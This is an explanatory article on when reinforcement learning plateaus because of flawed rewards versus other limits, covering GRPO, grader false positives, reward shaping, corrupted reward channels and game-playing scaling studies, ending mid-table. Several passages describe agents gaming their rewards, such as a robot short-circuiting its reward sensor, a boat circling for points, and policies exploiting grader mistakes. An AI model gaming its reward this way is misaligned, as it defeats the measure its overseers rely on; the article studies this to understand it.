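# Reward-limited ceilings in reinforcement learning, and whether language-model post-training saturates

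## What is a reward-limited ceiling, and what else can make learning level off?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Engineers use it on game-playing programs, robots and large language models, which first learn to predict text and then go through a further stage called post-training. Scores tend to climb steeply and then level off. Sometimes the reward itself sets the level, because the agent has learned everything it can from the reward or has learned to score well without doing the task as intended. This is called a reward-limited ceiling. Many other things can also flatten a learning curve, and the resulting curves look much alike.

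Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Nvidia, report in *BroRL* that they continued training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code, science and puzzles. With the same recipe, its maths score went from 61.69 to 62.08 after 225 more steps, and was 62.02 after 535, which took 134 hours on 64 graphics processors. A larger model might raise the score again, as might fresh problems, a more accurate scoring rule, or more attempts at each problem.

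### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of reward

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a language model, it is the probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, such as a finished game, one trial with a robot arm, or a whole response. For maths and programming tasks, the reward usually comes from a grader, which is software that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Many papers call the grader a verifier. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

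The true reward is the score the designer cares about, whether or not anyone can compute it during training. The proxy reward is the number the algorithm actually receives. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that defining the true reward involves a choice. A designer who wants valid reasoning, for example, has to count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a failure.

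To measure the two rewards separately, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic, where answers are easy to check exactly, and deliberately built mistakes into the grader that supplied the training reward. The exact check served as an oracle grader, which they treated as correct and used only for measurement. Both graders scored the same rollouts, so a gap between their scores cannot come from a failure to generalise to new problems. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) instead describes reward hacking as training reward rising to its plateau while the score on held-out problems fails to follow. That pattern also appears when a policy has learned its training problems but does not generalise.

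### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the language-model work here uses policy gradients. The algorithm samples rollouts, computes the small parameter change that would make each one more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. The update follows the average of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward and π the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation. It also shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the policy's typical reward on that prompt, does not bias the average direction, and that a good baseline makes the updates much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

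Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, gets it from the other responses to the same prompt. It samples G responses, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ.

Suppose the policy generates four responses to one problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes the probability of the first response up and the probabilities of the other three down.

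If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, so the rewards from that problem contribute nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Learning can therefore stall even when the grader works perfectly. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or hold back, notes that such groups are common when a model is confidently right or confidently wrong. Losing the signal matters more when the model is confidently wrong, because those prompts have the most left to teach it. In the flat run at Nvidia, only 41% of the sampled responses remained after a filter removed all-correct and all-wrong groups.

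How often a group contains both correct and incorrect responses depends on how often the policy succeeds. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.05, this chance is 5% for one attempt and 56% for sixteen. In GRPO, a group of four responses to such a problem is all wrong about 81% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 44% of the time.

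Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from the starting model's. The algorithm then maximises average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages degenerate outputs that happen to score well, but it can also keep the policy from reaching the best score it otherwise could.

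### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

Graders err in two directions. One that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", which is a false negative. A thin set of tests may pass a program with a bug in it, which is a false positive. The following counts are invented, for a grader that has scored 100 responses:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
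| Wrong responses | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, here 4/40 = 10%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 12/60 = 20%. Youden's J combines them as 1 − FPR − FNR, here 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of noisy graders, writes the same quantity as the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 0.9 − 0.2. J is therefore how much more reward a correct response gets than a wrong one, on average. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts everything, or accepts responses at random, has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong responses get more reward on average than correct ones.

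In the four-response example, a single false positive changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages to +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update reinforces one wrong response as strongly as the correct one. A false negative on the only correct response makes all four rewards 0, so there is no update. The combined effect of such errors over a run depends heavily on whether they are random.

The table also shows why the training reward is a poor guide to the true score. The grader accepted 48 responses, though only 40 were correct. If the two error rates stay fixed, the average proxy reward equals FPR + J × (share correct), which here is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. A policy that always answered correctly would average 0.9 from this grader, so its training curve would level off at 0.9. But the error rates can change during training because they are averages over the current policy's responses.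 Some false positives are exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to produce them.

### Speed and ceiling

A ceiling, or asymptote, is the level of true performance that a training set-up approaches as compute grows without limit. Speed is how quickly it approaches that level. Either can change without the other, and they are very hard to tell apart in short runs.

Two hypothetical runs both start at a true score of 0.4. Run A has a ceiling of 0.9 and halves its distance to that ceiling every 200 steps. Run B has a ceiling of 0.7 and halves its distance every 50 steps. At step 100, run B leads by 0.63 to 0.55. They cross at around step 250, and by step 400 run A leads by 0.78 to 0.70. Someone choosing between them based on their scores at step 100 would pick run B, even though it levels off at a lower score.

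Egashira and colleagues have terms for this distinction. Training is "delayed" when the oracle score trails that of a run with a clean grader but eventually reaches a similar value, and it "plateaus" when the oracle score rises and then settles lower. Other researchers fit a curve with one parameter for the ceiling and another for the speed. With either method, the ceiling is partly an extrapolation, because every run ends.

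### What else can flatten the curve

A flat stretch in the true score, or in what the experimenter takes to be the true score, has at least six explanations besides the reward:

- The task may have no room left, since nobody scores above 100%.
- The model may be too small; in experiments that Wang and colleagues summarise, a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters on a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.
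- Exploration may have failed, meaning that the policy never samples the kind of response that would earn a reward and so never gets the chance to reinforce it.
- The training data may be exhausted, with every remaining problem either solved each time or out of reach.
- The optimiser may be at fault, through a bad learning rate, a heavy KL penalty or a setting that quietly discards most of the rollouts.
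- The final test may itself contain errors: Gupta and Joshi report that the step which extracts the answer from a response can alone shift scores on a maths benchmark by up to 10 points.

Too little exploration seems to partly explain why the Nvidia run levelled off. Liu and colleagues went back to the 3,000-step model and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. The maths score reached 63.03, against 62.02 with the unchanged recipe. The new run lasted longer (174 hours), but it had already reached 62.62 after 98 hours. The extra attempts are the most likely cause of this gain of about one point, but the team also cut the number of problems per step from 512 to 128 and raised the learning rate, and either change could have contributed.

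### A definition by intervention

The learning curve alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so a workable definition has to rely on an experiment. A ceiling is reward-limited if improving the reward would raise it while everything else stayed the same, including the model, the problems, the number of attempts and the optimiser's settings. The experimenter has to measure the result with the true reward, or the best available stand-in for it, because changing the proxy also changes the scale of its scores.

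Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) come close to running that experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on 374 short Python problems. In one version, the reward came from running each program against its tests. In two others, a second language model, the judge, read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. All versions were evaluated on 90 other problems by running the tests. The model scored 0.487 before training. With executed tests, it peaked at 0.900, averaged over four runs. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it levelled off, peaking at 0.871 and finishing at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652.

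The large gap between 0.704 and 0.900 is decent evidence that the weak judge was holding the policy back. But it does not measure a ceiling, because each judge had only one run and the weak judge's curve turned down instead of levelling off. The gap between the 30-billion judge and real execution is small enough that repeat runs could shrink it. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell which property of the judges caused the difference. The definition does not require identifying that property, though anyone choosing a grader would want to know it.

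When several things change at once, it is hard to tell how much the reward was limiting learning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an unreviewed book by one practitioner, describes an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent was rewarded only for whether its final answer matched, and it levelled off below a smaller published agent. Verma attributes much of this to the reward. Giving partial credit for half-right answers raised the plateau somewhat, but this coincided with two changes to the algorithm, so the reward's share of the gain is unknown. A separate fix left the reward alone and let the agent take up to four turns per question. Accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 points, which shows that a turn limit had caused a good part of the ceiling on those questions.

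Two limits can also hold at the same time. Nobody changed the grader in the Nvidia experiment with 512 attempts, so a better grader might also have helped that model. Which limit applies can also differ between policies trained with the same grader. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy cannot exploit a grader's mistake if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers it. A small model may level off for lack of capacity, while a larger one trained on the same reward may level off because it has found the mistake.

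## When does a flawed reward lower the ceiling, and when does it only slow learning?

A flaw in the reward lowers the ceiling if it changes which policy earns the most reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. If its rewards are noisy copies of these values, it still learns to choose A with enough practice, and reaches a true value of 1.0. If the rewards are instead 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, it settles on B. Its reward then rises to 1.0, but its true value stays at 0.7 however long it trains.

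The problem with the second reward is that it swaps the top two actions. By other measures, it does not look especially bad. It puts C last, no value is off by more than 0.3, and its correlation with the true values across the three actions is 0.88.

### Noise and rescaling

Noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the average reward of any action, and therefore of any policy, but it does increase the number of tries the agent needs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent tries A and B ten times each, B will have the higher observed average about a quarter of the time. This falls to about 2% after 100 tries each, and practically zero after 1,000. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of tries needed for the same reliability.

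The guarantee assumes unlimited samples of every action, so an agent that gives up on A after a few unlucky tries will never correct its mistake. The errors must also average zero for each action separately. Errors of −0.2 on A, +0.2 on B and 0 on C average zero across the three actions, but they change the rewards to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, so B again has the highest reward.

Positive rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number and may add a constant, also preserves the ranking. A grader with the same fixed error rates for every response rescales rewards this way on average, as long as Youden's J is above zero.

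Rescaling rewards or adding a constant to them can change which policy is best in two common training setups. With a KL penalty, smaller rewards make the penalty relatively heavier. If the agent starts by choosing the three actions equally often and β is 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a true score of 0.99, and halving the rewards lowers it to 0.93. If episodes vary in length, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours policies that make episodes last longer.

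### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so designers add intermediate bonuses to guide the agent. This is called reward shaping, and a careless bonus can change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a bicycle moving along a line of positions towards a goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching it and a penalty of 1 for each step. If the designer adds 3 to every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. With no time limit, riding back and forth eventually earns more reward than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

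Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to each step:

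F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. For the bicycle, Klassen sets the potentials to 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, with no discounting. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without any bonus.

The same cancellation happens over any sequence of steps. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the potential that the first step added. After T steps only two terms remain:

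total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term goes to zero over an infinite horizon if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, which leaves the full ranking of policies unchanged.

In practice episodes end, and the leftover term then depends on where the agent finishes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the shaped return is then a different problem from maximising the original one. The usual repair is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of this repair in tasks whose only reward is at the goal. All episodes that miss the goal then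 have the same return, however close they came, so a designer might prefer to give up the guarantee for faster learning.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of bonuses written by language models, notes that its bonuses are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy and that giving one at every step can favour longer episodes.

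Potential-based bonuses can still greatly change the speed of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial action-value estimates already include the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one can slow it arbitrarily by directing exploration to the wrong places, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). Performance in a badly shaped run could stay flat for a long time even though the optimal policy has not changed.

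### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses reward errors that do not average out. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function for that state converts it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

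Better learning makes this problem worse. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, converges in simple settings to the policy with the highest observed reward. If that policy is to stand in the shower, more training only makes the robot do so more reliably.

Everitt and colleagues measure the damage from a flawed reward as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its environment would. Over a very long run, regret per step is the gap between the true reward per step that the agent reaches and the best attainable.

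Their first theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and because its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, it can only do well in one by doing badly in the other. Under these assumptions, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking a cake.

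Limiting the number of errors is not enough to fix this. In a second theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows at most q states are corrupt, where q is at least 2, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are plentiful. They still construct environments in which regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, that limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does just as badly, for almost any prior beliefs. These are worst-case environments, built so that the agent ends up choosing a corrupt state, so the result cannot be used to estimate the loss in an ordinary task.

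Being able to check a state's reward from another state does help. For instance, the robot could receive a supervisor's assessment of the shower while in another room. The agent can work out the true reward in finite time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. If the agent then maximises the true reward, its regret per step falls to zero.

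### When can a proxy be gamed?

Training rarely finds the exact optimum of any reward, so it also matters what happens along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether raising the proxy reward could ever lower the true one. Write J₁(π) for the average true return of policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

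J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties do not count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy may score policies equally even when the true reward ranks them differently.

Their main illustration is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean and scores the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The last column here adds the true score the robot could end with if it maximised the proxy perfectly.

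| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | True score at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 2 or 3, out of 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 1, 2 or 3, out of 3 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 4.5, out of 4.5 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 5.5, out of 5.5 |

Whether a proxy is hackable does not determine whether it lowers the ceiling. In the first row the proxy is unhackable, but the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen and may stop at 2. In the last row the proxy is hackable, because switching from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 and lowers the true score from 3 to 2.5. But a robot that maximises this proxy still cleans the whole house.

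In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can choose at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It also holds among only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only the nearly deterministic ones.

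This happens because average return weights each reward by how often the policy collects it. If actions A, B and C again have true values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, a proxy that assigns them 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 keeps them in the right order. A policy that chooses A and C half the time each has a true value of 0.6, below the 0.7 for always choosing B. Under the proxy, the mixed policy still scores 0.6, but always choosing B scores 0.4. Changing the spacing between the actions' values therefore reverses the ranking of these two policies, although A is still the best choice under both rewards.

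Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward exists for any finite set of policies that differ in how often they visit each state and action. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies.

They call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts reversals of any size, including those between policies that training would never visit. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which are usually harmless. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem because a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

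*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward. In the formula from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the starting policy. Under the proxy of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, an agent that starts by choosing equally among the three actions improves its true return from 0.63 to 0.7, so this is not hacking. An agent that starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% falls from 0.75 to 0.7, which is hacking, even though both agents have the same ceiling.

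### Limited agents may need a different reward

The results so far mostly concern agents that can find and carry out the best policy for whatever reward they get. For a more limited agent, the true reward may not be the best one to train on. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected true score, called fitness, across the environments it may face. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), studies how to find such a reward.

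Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a Q-learning agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst even though drinking had no direct value. Every reward that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. Too large a penalty lowered fitness because the agent spent too little time eating.

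This experiment is mostly evidence about learning speed. The agent lived for 75,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning eventually finds the optimal policy for its reward. An agent rewarded only for eating should therefore catch up if it lived long enough.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied limits that more training does not remove. One agent searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when it was in the same spot, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. Trained on the true reward of 1 per worm, it averaged 0.0000086 worms per step, far below the 0.0060 from random movement. The best reward in their search gave most of its weight to actions the agent had not taken recently, and raised the average to 0.0745. An agent that could keep track of where it had looked reached 0.1153. The best reward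 depended on the agent's history, so it made up for some of the missing memory.

In another experiment the agent could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A reward other than the true one helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference once the agent could plan eight or more steps, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from replacing the true reward.

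The quality of a reward therefore depends partly on how well a particular agent can learn from it. A run that levels off with a perfect grader may still have a reward-limited ceiling, because the same agent could perform better with a different reward. Sorg and colleagues searched for such rewards by simulating their agents under many candidates and measuring how much true reward the agents earned under each. This is easy in a nine-square grid but much harder when a single training run takes days.

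## What have game-playing agents shown about ceilings set by the reward?

Games are convenient for studying reward-limited ceilings because the software that runs a game also computes the score. Researchers can train an agent on an altered reward and still measure the result with the original score. Many board games also have an exact reward, because the goal is to win and the rules determine who has won. If learning levels off in such a game, errors in the reward cannot be the cause.

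### Board games with an exact reward

Much of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a board game by playing against itself. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a tree search uses it to look ahead. The network then trains on the moves the search preferred and on the results of the games. Researchers compare the trained agents by Elo rating, in which only differences matter. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

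E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Each run levelled off at its own rating, but the best rating achievable rose by about 500 points with every tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. For a fixed amount of compute, performance fell predictably as the board grew.

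Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five pieces. They trained networks with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons for 10,000 steps, and repeated each run six times. Ten times as many parameters raised the rating by about 350 points in both games. Ten times as much compute raised it by about 220 when the network was the best size for the compute available. They do not know why this second gain is so much smaller than in Hex. The cause could be the games themselves, or that Jones made larger networks deeper as well as wider.

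The ratings flattened only for the largest networks, and Neumann and Gros checked whether those agents had run out of room to improve. In Connect Four, they played them against a solver that never makes a mistake, and the agents whose ratings had flattened were within 10 points of it. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times as much search per move and using a four-terabyte database of solved positions to make it play optimally before the eighteenth move. The largest agents came close to this opponent too.

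Below perfect play, network size set the ceiling that ratings approached with more training steps. A small network levelled off well short of perfect play, and a larger one trained with the same reward for wins and losses did better. This does not rule out a reward-limited ceiling for the small network. Sorg and colleagues showed that a limited agent can do better with a reward other than the true one, and these experiments did not test other rewards.

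Network size may also explain why DeepMind's original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero agents improved very little late in training. Neumann and Gros estimate that, if the same scaling law applies to Go and chess, a network up to 100 times larger would have played better for the same training time. Whether the law applies is very uncertain, because those games are much larger and DeepMind used a different type of network.

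### Measuring progress when the score is uneven

Scores in video games don't always rise as smoothly as Elo ratings. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little additional skill. A learning curve can therefore become steeper or flatter just because of how the game awards points.

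In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measure performance in units of compute, using a family of models that differ in size but train in the same way. The intrinsic performance of a policy is the least compute that any model in the family needs to reach the same average return. For example, every policy that averages 15 points in StarPilot has the same intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that any model in the family needs to average 15 points.

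They tested this on three simple video games in easy and hard modes, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. After an early phase of training, one formula fitted all of them:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are positive constants they fitted separately for each task. The first term on the right shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the agent gets more experience. With unlimited experience the second term disappears, and intrinsic performance levels off at a value that depends only on N. In Dota 2, their fitted exponents imply that doubling N multiplies this value by about 2.5, though they warn that the exponents are uncertain.

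Intrinsic performance is less useful for finding the ceiling of a whole model family. It describes a score by the compute that some model needed to reach it, so it cannot predict scores that no model has reached. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues also used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Their fit became worse at high ratings, and they conjecture that the models were nearing the family's maximum skill, but they had too little data there to estimate that limit. They also did not vary the reward, so the experiment cannot show whether a different reward would have changed the limit.

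### Larger networks that play worse

Even with an exact reward, a larger network can play worse than a smaller one. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and on Oware, a seed-capturing board game. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

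Their explanation starts from how often each board position occurs. Under Zipf's law, the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α. Words in ordinary text roughly follow this law, and so do board positions, largely because games branch. If players choose at random among b moves, and different sequences never lead to the same position, there are bᵏ possible positions after k moves, each occurring in one game out of bᵏ. The n-th most common position then has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. Neumann and Gros measured α between about 0.8 and 1.0 in games between trained agents.

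The quantization model, a theory of language models, uses Zipf's law to explain why larger models improve so regularly. It assumes that a model learns separate tasks in order of frequency and that each takes up a fixed amount of capacity. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common task is proportional to k^(−α). A model that has learned the n most common tasks still fails on the rest, and if α is above 1, their combined frequency shrinks in proportion to n^(1−α). Performance then follows a power law in model size. AlphaZero fits parts of this account. Its networks predicted the winner more accurately from common positions than from rare ones, even though a conventional solver takes much longer to evaluate the common ones.

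Neumann and Gros also changed the amount of randomness in trained Connect Four agents' moves. This changed the distribution of positions, and the benefit from larger networks changed with it. But the theory's formula does not apply directly, because it requires α above 1, it describes prediction error instead of playing strength, and board positions are not separate tasks.

In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces as they go, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in training. Larger Oware networks predicted the result better from late positions but worse from early ones, where a good choice of move matters more. In the largest network, errors on early positions fell at first and later rose again, so the network seems to have forgotten part of what it had learned. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the late positions were harder to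 forget because their correct evaluations barely changed as the agents improved. Removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem.

In Oware, the true score fell as models grew, even though the reward was simply winning. This matters for diagnosing a plateau, even without a settled mechanism, because researchers often take such a fall as a sign that the models are exploiting the reward.

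### Clipped scores in Atari games

Atari games offer a simple case of a proxy reward because for years researchers trained agents on a distorted version of the score. DeepMind's DQN agent clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet and eating a ghost worth up to 1,600 points both counted as 1. An agent trained this way learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. The distortion does limited harm because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out, that strategy works well in many Atari games.

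Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games with clipped rewards, and again with the original rewards and a method called Pop-Art. Pop-Art tracks the typical size of the values the network has to predict and rescales them to a standard range. After 200 million frames, they compared the agents by true score, on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human 100%.

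Agents trained with Pop-Art on unclipped rewards did at least as well as agents trained on clipped ones in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points in favour of unclipped rewards, but the mean was 34 because large gains in some games outweighed large losses in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher, as we would expect if clipping had imposed a reward-limited ceiling.

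In Time Pilot, training on the true rewards led to a lower score than training on clipped rewards. The agent trained on true rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this result to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents optimize only for the next dozen or so seconds.

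The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, because adding Pop-Art also changed the learning algorithm. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran a third version with unclipped rewards and no Pop-Art, but did not test clipped rewards with Pop-Art. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the updates varied across games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) found that agents without Pop-Art learned nothing from unclipped rewards on at least half of the 57 games.

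*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows the same problem in a much simpler setting, a small game called Catch in which the agent catches a falling object. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change the ranking of policies, but it reduced the score of A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, from 0.993 to 0.002. With Pop-Art added, A2C scored 0.996 on the multiplied rewards. When the rewards were 1,000 times smaller than normal, A2C did not learn to play with or without Pop-Art.

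The failure on Catch fits the definition of a reward-limited ceiling, since dividing the rewards by 1,000 would have fixed it. But changing the optimiser fixed it too. The original algorithm could not use the rewards at that scale, even though they contained all the information the agent needed.

The measured benefit of the true reward depends on the algorithm that learns from it, which makes it still harder to say how much clipping itself hurts performance. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that uses a function to compress large value estimates instead of clipping the rewards. In earlier Atari experiments, this method performed significantly better than Pop-Art, and later agents adopted it.

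### Rewards learned from human preferences

A learned reward is a proxy that improves with more data, so its quality can be varied while the game stays the same. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one in each pair. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that it assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

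P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A difference of 1 between the totals corresponds to a 73% chance. The agent trained on the learned reward while people kept comparing new clips of its play.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on the true score, and others on preferences from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points. The simulated judge made no mistakes about the true reward, so any loss came from having to infer the reward from a limited number of comparisons. The results differed by game:

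| Game | Learned reward compared with the true score as reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
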